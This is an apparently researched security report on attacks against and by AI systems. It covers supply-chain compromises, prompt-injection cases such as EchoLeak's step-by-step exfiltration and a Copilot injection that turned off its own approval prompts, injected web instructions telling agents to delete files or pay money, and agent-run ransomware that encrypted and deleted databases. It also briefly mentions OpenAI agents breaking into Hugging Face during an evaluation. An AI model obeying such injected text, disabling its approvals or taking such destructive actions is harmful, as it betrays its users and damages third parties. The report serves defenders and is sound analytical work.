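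Salesloft later traced the theft to its own GitHub account, which the attacker had entered between March and June. From there the attacker reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The same theft would have worked against a calendar or survey tool with the same permissions, because it didn't require tricking the chat agent. Google estimated that the attack might have affected more than 700 organisations. Several victims disclosed details, unlike in the October LiteLLM attack. Cloudflare, for instance, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them, although it saw no sign of misuse.

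The attack on users of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, involved a model. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm. According to the maintainers' advisory, a workflow in their GitHub repository handled the titles of proposed changes unsafely, so an outsider could put commands in a title and use them to steal the project's publishing token. The Trivy theft six months later also started with a mistake in this kind of workflow, which runs with the project's own permissions when a stranger proposes a change.

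Once installed, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. It used them to search for wallets and other sensitive files, disabling their permission prompts where it could. It then posted the results to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Using the victim's assistant helps an attacker because the assistant already has access to the files and the malware needs less search code of its own.

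However, most of the damage would probably have happened without the assistants. The malware also collected GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code, and Wiz found that the assistants sometimes refused the request. Still, the case shows that attackers can use an installed assistant against its user.

**Amazon Q.** An attacker tried something similar a month earlier with Amazon's coding assistant. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the build settings for the assistant's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor contained a GitHub token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add instructions to the extension's public code, and Amazon included them in version 1.84.0. The instructions were for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

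Amazon said that the malicious code reached users but could not run because it contained a syntax error. The company removed the code in version 1.85.0 and replaced the token. Amazon had an interest in reporting that no customer was harmed, but no victim has publicly contradicted it. Amazon's review did not keep the attacker's instructions out of an official release, so it was the syntax error that protected users.

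**MCP servers and agent add-ons.** An MCP server can be malicious without misleading a model. Chu's example hides instructions in its tool descriptions, but the postmark-mcp package used a simpler method. The package, which let agents send messages through the e-mail service Postmark, was not made by Postmark. Its first versions worked as expected, but in September 2025 Koi Security, a firm that sells protection against malicious add-ons, reported that version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every e-mail to an address the publisher controlled. The agent still behaved correctly, and a user who had tested an earlier version would have had good reason to trust the package.

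Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package by assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users. This is little more than a guess, because download counts have the same weaknesses here as they do for LiteLLM, and Koi had no measurement to support the fraction. The changed code is much firmer evidence, because anyone with a copy of the package could read it.

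Attackers have also used marketplaces for add-ons. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can learn new tasks from skills, which are folders of instructions and code that other users publish on a site called ClawHub. Koi examined 2,857 skills in early 2026 and judged 341 to be malicious, nearly all of them from a single campaign. Many told users that the skill needed an extra program, which stole passwords. Users had to install the program themselves, much as in older scams with fake software updates. One group could thus easily list hundreds of malicious skills in a new marketplace, but Koi's count does not measure how many people installed one or lost anything.

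## Has prompt injection been used in real attacks?

Attackers have used prompt injection outside the laboratory, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. Researchers have demonstrated serious attacks on widely used products. Security firms have found injected instructions on public websites, but most were crude, and the firms did not show that any of them worked. There is less evidence of harm to real victims. One of the best-documented cases is a February 2026 attack on users of Cline, a coding assistant.

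### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the application has fetched as one sequence of tokens, and it writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. The markers that show where each part begins are also tokens. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than those in a document, but nothing in the software forces it to.

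David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who thought of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. He gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

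Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because in both, an attacker supplies data that takes effect as an instruction. Developers can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the data as a separate value. The database never runs that value, whatever characters it contains, so the fix also works against inputs nobody has thought of yet. LiteLLM's developers repaired CVE-2026-42208 this way.

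A prompt has no equivalent of the separate value. David C argues that developers who label some text as data, or train a model to give it less weight, are adding a distinction that does not exist in the underlying technology. He suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a model.

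Chu found the same pattern in a survey of the research literature. Chu traced every attack on agents' tools in the survey to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives an outsider's text the authority that belongs to its user. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, so nobody has independently checked the result, but it agrees with David C's account.

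The harm an injection can do depends on what the program around the model allows. It can cause a chatbot that only summarises pages to mislead its reader, or an agent with access to e-mail and files to send those files to an attacker.

### EchoLeak: stealing data from Copilot with an e-mail

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mails, documents and chats. Aim Labs, the research team of a firm that sold security for AI, discovered it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", because text from outside the organisation made the model use data meant only for insiders. The attack went through these stages, which *EchoLeak* (2025) sets out together with the safeguards it got past:

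1. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing instructions. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not recognise them, partly because they read as if they were meant for a person.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. While looking for relevant material, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the e-mail's instructions and put sensitive information into the address of an image in its reply. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
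4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It could contact only approved sites, so the attacker used a Microsoft Teams address that was on the approved list.
5. The Microsoft service behind that address fetched the image for Copilot and passed the information on to the attacker.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because nobody had to open the e-mail or follow a link, although the employee did have to use Copilot. If either the link removal or the list of approved sites had worked as intended, the data would not have leaked, even though the model had followed the e-mail's instructions.

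Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 and reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

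Microsoft also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft holds most of the relevant records. Still, based on the public evidence, EchoLeak was a demonstration that an injection could get past several safeguards in a finished product, and there is no reason to think that criminals had exploited the flaw first.

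Microsoft repaired the service itself, so customers had nothing to install. They also learn little about such flaws. For example, Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* describes a later flaw in the same product as a command injection that could disclose information, and says Microsoft has already dealt with it. The notice does not explain whether an attacker would exploit the flaw through injected text.

### A coding assistant that could switch off its own approvals

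Coding assistants can edit files and run commands, so they usually ask the user before doing anything risky. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an injection could remove this step in GitHub Copilot, a different Microsoft product that runs in the Visual Studio Code editor. The assistant could change project files without asking, including the editor's settings file, so an injection could make it turn on a setting that approved all later actions automatically.

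Instructions hidden in source code or on a web page could therefore make the assistant turn off approvals and run an attacker's commands on the developer's computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in that month's updates. Like EchoLeak, the attack required both a model that followed the hidden instructions and a program that let the model do too much. Microsoft could fix the program without changing the model.

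An attack that reaches a coding agent through a website isn't always a prompt injection. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, corrected his discussion of an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code after a reader pointed out that the model never followed any instructions from the website. He agreed, and described the case as an attack through the agent's environment. A report that describes what happened on a machine but not what the model read may therefore not show whether prompt injection was used.

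### Injected instructions on public websites

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases common in known injections. Its researchers had the Gemini model sort the results by intent, then checked those results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

The real injections were mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for the reader's assistant to delete the files on its machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and it did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

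The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described twelve cases of prompt injection that the company's own monitoring had detected. The most deliberate was a page advertising "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, to get an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker had labelled the methods in the page's code, which suggests they were trying many methods in the hope that one would work.

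Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review but says it knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use, so the case shows only that a scammer tried to deceive an AI reviewer. Other pages carried instructions meant to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid.

Unit 42's severity ratings need similar care because they are based on what each injection's author wanted. Unit 42 has little information about which injections succeed. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling any model that reads the page to delete its database as critical, although a program that summarises web pages normally has no database to delete. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the injections, while 28.6% only tried to produce irrelevant output. About 38% of the injected text was visible on the page.

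A third survey, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, found attempts to commit fraud and steal API keys on live sites. Forcepoint, like Palo Alto Networks, sells web security. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. People also copy such text from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of a common operator.

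The surveys may make attackers look less capable than they are. Google and Forcepoint both searched for stock phrases, so they were more likely to miss injections worded in other ways. They also looked at public websites, where injections are easiest to find. An attacker who wanted one company's documents would have more reason to send an e-mail, as in EchoLeak, and no public archive would contain that e-mail.

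### Did Wiz's decoys record prompt injections?

Wiz's 90-day honeypot study describes attacks that sound more serious, in which attackers injected prompts into decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, a general tool for automating tasks. Wiz calls the technique blind prompt injection, after an older method for attacking websites. The attacker cannot see the result of the injected command, so the command makes the server look up an internet address the attacker controls. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the command ran.

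The lookups identified each target separately. After a successful lookup, the attackers had the server download further commands from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. This kept the commands out of the application's logs and let the attackers change them later. In the successful sessions, the attackers ended by installing a cryptocurrency miner on the server.

However, the claim that a prompt started the commands is an inference. Wiz acknowledges that it does not have the text the attackers sent. It reconstructed the example prompt it prints from published injection techniques and the record of which programs had started which others.

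The recorded activity is good evidence that attackers ran commands on the decoys, confirmed that the commands had worked and installed miners, but much weaker evidence of how they got in. An agent that obeys an injected prompt and opens a command shell leaves a record of the AI server starting a shell, and an attacker who exploits an ordinary code-execution flaw in the same server can leave the same record.

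The miner was in Node-RED's own folder, which also allows another explanation. Node-RED can run system commands as an ordinary step in a workflow, so an attacker with access to its editor doesn't need a model. Wiz doesn't report whether its decoys had a working model connected to a tool that could run commands. Some of the attackers may well have used prompts, but to establish this, Wiz would need a recorded prompt followed by the model's request to use the tool.

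### Cline: from a bug report to developers' computers

The attack on Cline is better evidence because it reached real users. Early in 2026, Cline's developers were using Anthropic's Claude to sort new bug reports in their public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went into Claude's prompt. Claude could run commands in the build system.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a title could make Claude run an outsider's code, and that the outsider could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. He reported this on 1 January, received no answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow but left one exposed publishing token active.

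On 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. That version also installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, without asking the user. People downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

Cline confirmed the unauthorised release. The link to prompt injection depends more on the account of Khan, who says that someone found his test code and used it against Cline. His account fits the timing and the kind of token the attacker held, so prompt injection is the most likely way the attacker got access. The damage was limited because the release installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, but it could have installed a program that stole passwords.

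The attack closely resembles the one on Nx six months earlier, in which the build system ran commands from a title, except that at Cline a model read the title first. In both cases the developers had made the old mistake of connecting untrusted text to powerful credentials, and the model gave the attacker a new way to exploit it.

Other incidents come close without being confirmed cases of prompt injection:

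- The instructions planted in Amazon's coding assistant reached users, but Amazon said they could not run.
- In the Nx attack, malware that was already on the victim's computer gave orders to the installed assistants, so no model had mistaken data for an instruction.
- The operator whom Sysdig watched on Langflow did insert prompts, but only after exploiting an ordinary software flaw.

Neither of the two further events that Chu cites as confirmation shows that attackers are exploiting agents. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers used the AI as their own tool. The other event is a vulnerability in a browser extension called ShadowPrompt, but a vulnerability doesn't show that anyone attacked through it.

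The public record probably misses some real cases. An agent hijacked by prompt injection takes permitted actions with its own valid credentials, so investigators can recognise the attack only if someone has kept the text the model read.

### How well can automated tools repair these flaws?

Ma and colleagues reviewed 2,888 flaws and found that 41 (1.4%) were in-the-loop flaws, which work only if a model takes some action. In an earlier dataset they examined, the figure was 11 of 1,229 (0.9%). These are shares of published flaws, mostly in open-source components, so they do not measure how often attackers use prompt injection or how many companies are exposed to it.

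The researchers also tested whether AI tools could repair the 41 flaws, using all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built and worked properly and the patch blocked every test attack. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than their average for ecosystem flaws in AI software.

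The results ranged from 7.3% to 53.7%, and the choice of model made a large difference. Configurations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged about 10%, while those with the newer GPT-5.2-Codex averaged about 36%. The overall average therefore says little about what the best current tools can do. The best configuration combined GPT-5.2-Codex with a tool called OpenHands:

| What the program does with the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best configuration |
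|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code | 20 | 15 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Lets it choose or direct a tool | 7 | 2 |
| Displays it | 4 | 1 |
| Parses it or passes it to other code | 3 | 2 |

Flaws in the first group are easier to repair, probably because the dangerous operation is in one obvious place. The last groups are too small for firm conclusions. The tools repaired none of the display flaws in 15 of the 20 configurations, but there were only four such flaws, and two of the tools could attempt only two of them.

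Ma and colleagues found that 72.3% of unsuccessful patches either stopped the attack but broke something users needed, or kept the program working but left it open to attack. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, an attacker could make the model write web code that would run in another user's browser. The repair tool made this code harmless in one part of the program, but some messages bypassed that part. The developers had put their own check at the last step before display, which every message had to pass. The tool's failure resembles Langflow's incomplete fixes.

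The comparison with conventional software bugs is less reliable. The preprint reports a gap of 15.5 points, which matches the average of seven scores it takes from public leaderboards and model makers' reports. Six of the seven come from SWE-bench, which consists mostly of ordinary programming problems, so the comparison is between different tasks as well as different kinds of flaw.

Even the gap with ecosystem flaws may partly reflect other differences. When the researchers adjusted for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, the odds of repairing an in-the-loop flaw were a little under 60% of the odds for an ecosystem flaw. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the figure was 78%, but the preprint gives no margin of error for it.

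In these tests, the researchers fed the program fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model. A successful repair therefore means that the program stays safe after the model produces harmful output, but it does not make the model better at resisting injection.

### Can developers patch prompt injection, or only contain it?

Some people think developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it, because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' designers had mostly reported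 attack success rates near zero. A defence that stops known injections may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who studies it.

Experience with finished products supports the same view. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) writes that similar thefts had already worked against a dozen products. He expects the flaw in any system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Google has a commercial reason to call its assistant secure, but in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

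One argument for relying more on patching is that makers do fix individual flaws. Microsoft repaired both EchoLeak and the flaw in GitHub Copilot. NVIDIA's argument that such a flaw belongs to the application also implies that the application's developer can fix it. Unit 42 notes that developers train newer models to rank instructions by their source and to resist known attacks, which reduces the threat to some extent. Even David C, who says that a complete solution may never come, has not shown that one is impossible.

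A more ambitious approach uses software outside the model to enforce the missing boundary between instructions and data. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, described such a system in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model processes the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break security rules. An e-mail containing injected instructions can still make a summary false, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

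The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. This is probably the best evidence that developers can get firm guarantees without giving up most of an agent's usefulness. But someone still has to write the rules, and planning in advance works poorly for an agent that must decide its next step from what it reads. The guarantee comes from limiting what a deceived model can do, which is a form of containment.

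Much of the disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to fix. A maker can close a particular path from injected text to harm, as Microsoft did, but nobody has yet shown how to stop a general-purpose model from following instructions in text it should treat only as data. For now, it is safer for developers to assume that injection will succeed and to limit what the agent can do. If they are wrong, they have restricted the agent more than necessary, but wrongly relying on the model to resist injection could let an attacker use the agent's tools.

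David C suggests that designers limit an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While reading a stranger's e-mail, an agent would then have no more power than the stranger. Under that rule, Claude could still have sorted Cline's bug reports, but it could not have run commands in the build system at a stranger's request.

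## What changes when the attacker uses AI agents?

Attackers' AI agents have mostly got into systems the way human intruders do, through known flaws, default passwords and stolen credentials. Their advantage is being able to read an error message, rewrite a failed command and move to another target without waiting for a person. As before, AI software is exposed because it is often reachable from the internet and stores valuable keys.

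### JADEPUFFER: from a Langflow server to a ransomed database

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware attack, in which an intruder makes data unreadable and demands payment for its return. Sysdig calls the operator JADEPUFFER and believes a language model ran the whole operation. The agent entered through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow that the developers had fixed more than a year earlier.

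On the Langflow server, the agent searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to model providers. It copied Langflow's own database, which held more keys, and then looked for other services on the internal network. It logged in to a MinIO file store with the default username and password and took another pair of access keys. It also scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

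The main target was a separate production server that was also open to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that supplies an application's components with their settings. The agent logged in to the database as root, the account with full control. Sysdig did not see where the agent got the password, so the second stage may not have used the secrets stolen in the first.

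The agent tried several ways into Nacos, including a login bypass from 2021 and a login forged with the default signing key, which has been public since 2020. The forged login failed because the owner had changed the key. But the agent already controlled the database behind Nacos, so it added its own administrator account there.

It then encrypted all 1,342 Nacos configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand in a new table. After that it deleted whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data was already backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

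The code created a random encryption key, printed it once and did not save it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. That may be too strong, because the agent evidently received what its commands printed, so the key may still be in the operator's logs. Still, the victim had little reason to expect that paying would restore the settings.

### How strong is the evidence that a model was in charge?

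Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code that the attacker sent through the Langflow server. Many contained comments explaining why a step was worthwhile, for example by noting which databases were likely to be most valuable. Models often comment code that will be used only once, which people rarely do, so the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code. However, a person could have copied the code from a chatbot and run it.

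The timing is harder to explain that way. At 19:34:36 UTC, a login with the new Nacos administrator account failed. The agent tested two possible causes. It then sent a 15-line correction, 31 seconds after the failure, that deleted the account and created its password by a different method. The next login worked. A person might have approved each step that quickly, but could hardly have diagnosed the problem and written the code in 31 seconds.

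In sessions weeks apart, the agent also acted on ordinary sentences it found on the target, which a scanner that looks for fixed patterns would have ignored. Clark calls this text "planted" and mentions a "jail" that held a captured file, which suggests that the Langflow server was one of Sysdig's decoys. If so, the first stage shows what the agent would do on a real server, and only the second stage harmed a victim.

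Clark's last piece of evidence is the Bitcoin address in the ransom demand, which appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. A model could have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. However, the address also belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it, and Clark does not decide between the two explanations.

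A model therefore very likely chose and corrected the individual steps. The person's role is much less clear, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or settings. Someone may have selected the production server in advance and given the agent the server's root password.

### Was it the first attack of its kind?

Clark calls the case the first documented "agentic ransomware", meaning a complete extortion operation that a language model runs from beginning to end. Several earlier cases meet part of this definition:

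- In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a state-sponsored campaign against about 30 targets. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, but the purpose was espionage.
- Criminals with little expertise used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200, as TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* recounts from an Anthropic report of 2025. Here the model helped to write the malware, and the buyers still had to carry out the attacks.
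- The same Anthropic report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help write the ransom demands. This criminal threatened to publish the data and did not encrypt it.

JADEPUFFER may well be the first public case in which a model both ran the intrusion and encrypted the data. The broader claim that the model drove everything is unproven because the password is unexplained. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* notes that nearly all public knowledge of the case comes from one firm, Sysdig. ManageEngine adds that Sysdig has not disclosed the number of victims.

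In a follow-up, Sysdig reported that the same operator had begun using ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models. In the first attack, AI software was only the way in, but this time the attacker wanted to hold the model itself to ransom. Sysdig says that training one model can cost more than $500,000 and that an organisation cannot simply restore it. However, a trained model is a set of files, so an organisation that has backed them up can restore it.

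### An agent that gave up on Langflow

An agent also carried out the failed attack on CVE-2026-33017 that Unit 42 described. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used DeepSeek's model through an open-source framework called Hermes Agent and sent the agent instructions over Telegram. Unit 42 learned the details because the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed tools, keys and session logs to the internet.

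In one logged session, on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded public exploit code for the Langflow flaw and found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. Only one appeared vulnerable. That server lacked the update, but the attack failed because its owner had switched off automatic login and the agent had no identifier for a public workflow.

The agent then looked for a more promising flaw. It compared the number of exposed installations in ten product families and sorted exploit code on GitHub by popularity. It chose a flaw in n8n, a workflow tool similar to Langflow, partly because the flaw had a severity score of 10.0 and the exploit code had 258 stars.

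FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that accepted uploads without a login, and the agent found no such form on those three or on more than 50 other systems. The log ends after these checks. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task, although that does not prove there were none.

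Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets for this attacker, but that figure combines the agent's attempts with the attacker's manual ones. All the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks. In those attacks, the attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a networking product, and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a tool for writing Python notebooks.

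According to Unit 42, the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. The log only weakly supports this, since an ordinary scanner can also check the versions of 40 servers quickly. The agent's less common ability was choosing a new product and a new exploit after its first attempt failed. Unit 42 also argues that the agent nearly succeeded, because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is a fair reading of the Langflow attempt, but most of the systems the agent tried were unreachable or not vulnerable.

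The choice of model probably also mattered. The attacker had set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but there is little sign that either did much of the attacking. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported in November that attackers had used another open-source framework, Cairn, to breach targets autonomously. The failures in May are therefore no longer a good guide to what agents can achieve.

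AI agents have also attacked an AI company without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security evaluation. OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident in August, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*.

### The warnings from the FBI and CISA

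Hermes Agent is a general framework that the attacker adapted, whereas agentic offensive frameworks are built to automate the stages of a cyberattack. The best known of these is ARTEX. Amazon had caught its agents collecting keys to AI models before the FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November 2026.

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user states a goal in plain language, and several agents carry it out using a model from an outside provider. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since at least August and mostly run it on DeepSeek's cheaper models. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI does not say how many intrusions were that fast or how long comparable attacks by humans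 take.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes this count to Censys. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

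Accounts of the number of victims also differ. In the first version of its warning, the FBI said that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, the separate accounts of client organisations. A later version, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November, mentions only attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, or about 7% of those the attackers tried.

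| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, with manual attacks | More than 460 | Data taken from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 servers, all by hand |
| ConnectWise customers, with ARTEX | More than 2,250 tenants | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, with ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 compromised |

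The Vapor Panda figures come from the security firm CrowdStrike, as reported by iAfrica. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two articles' figures may measure different things, and the lower one is the safer estimate of confirmed victims.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) followed on 30 November. CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert is good evidence that these attacks reach real organisations, but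 it doesn't show how common they are or how often attackers got in through AI software.

### Do agents change only speed and scale?

CISA states that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The cases involving AI software largely support this. Neither JADEPUFFER nor the attacker in Unit 42's report needed prompt injection or any other flaw that depends on a model. The FBI lists SQL injection, server-side request forgery and missing logins among the methods seen in ARTEX attacks, and all three have occurred in Langflow or LiteLLM.

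Even the speed is not entirely new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that cyberattacks have always been automated and blames marketing departments for the alarm. A simple script can test a stolen key within ten seconds, as an operator did with hrbrmstr's decoy credentials. But a script stops or repeats itself when something happens that its author did not expect. JADEPUFFER's agent fixed its own failed login, and a list of techniques would not show that difference.

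Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out more by how they coordinate AI tools than by their technical skill. The sample includes only people whom one company caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* summarises the argument of Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, who sees a larger change in which organisations get attackers' attention. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only routine scans. Agents can closely examine an organisation's custom applications, forgotten subdomains and old code changes with little effort, so being obscure or unusual no longer protects it.

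The FBI's alert supports him, since it describes ARTEX as especially good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. A briefing of more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organisations had already suffered such attacks, also supports him. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that intruders had got in through forgotten systems and keys leaked in public code, among other routes. It adds that these frameworks can now use routes that were once too tedious for a human attacker. But people also broke into neglected systems before agents existed, so such cases alone do not show how much has changed.

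In Unit 42's log, however, the agent dropped Langflow partly because there were only 84 servers to attack, and it chose n8n because many people used it and a popular exploit existed. The ARTEX agents that Amazon recorded were also told to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects. Agents reduce the effort of attacking a target but don't eliminate it, so attackers may still direct them where they expect the best return.

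CISA and Roth disagree less than it first appears. CISA says that the frameworks increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, which implies that some systems now face attacks they would once have escaped. The evidence weakens the case for relying on obscurity, although it does not show that every obscure system gets close attention.

This matters for AI software because much of it is experimental or custom-built. A scanner can recognise an old version of Langflow, but it has no test for a mistake in a workflow that one company built for itself. An agent that reads the workflow might find it. The key behind LiteLLM's October compromise had been committed to a public repository months earlier, in an experimental project. There is no report that an agent found the key, but Roth expects agents to search old code changes, among other places.

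## Which weaknesses recur, and is AI software being singled out?

Attackers have exploited AI software mostly through two familiar mistakes: the software lets them in without a proper login, or it runs code they send. AI products accounted for about 3% of the flaws CISA added to its KEV catalogue in 2026, up from under half a percent in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two products, Langflow and LiteLLM. Some attackers look for AI software in particular because they want access to models, but many others appear to treat it like any other exposed server.

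### The AI entries in the KEV catalogue

Any count of flaws depends on which products qualify as AI software. The table covers products whose main purpose is to build, train, run or connect AI models. It leaves out general software that AI systems also use, such as the web framework Starlette. It includes a flaw only if a public record confirms that CISA had listed it by 27 November 2026.

Entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* can carry a code for the type of weakness, but these codes are narrow. For example, NIST gives one LiteLLM flaw the code for SQL injection and another the code for command injection. The table puts both in the category of running supplied code or commands, because the attacker's input became an instruction in each.

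| Weakness | Langflow | LiteLLM | MONAI Label | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken authentication | CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2025-34291, CVE-2026-9198 | CVE-2026-59822 | None | 4 |
| Running supplied code or commands | CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-33017, CVE-2026-0770, CVE-2026-9198 | CVE-2026-42208, CVE-2026-42271 | None | 6 |
| Path traversal | None | None | CVE-2026-133968 | 1 |
| Access to other users' data | CVE-2026-55255 | None | None | 1 |
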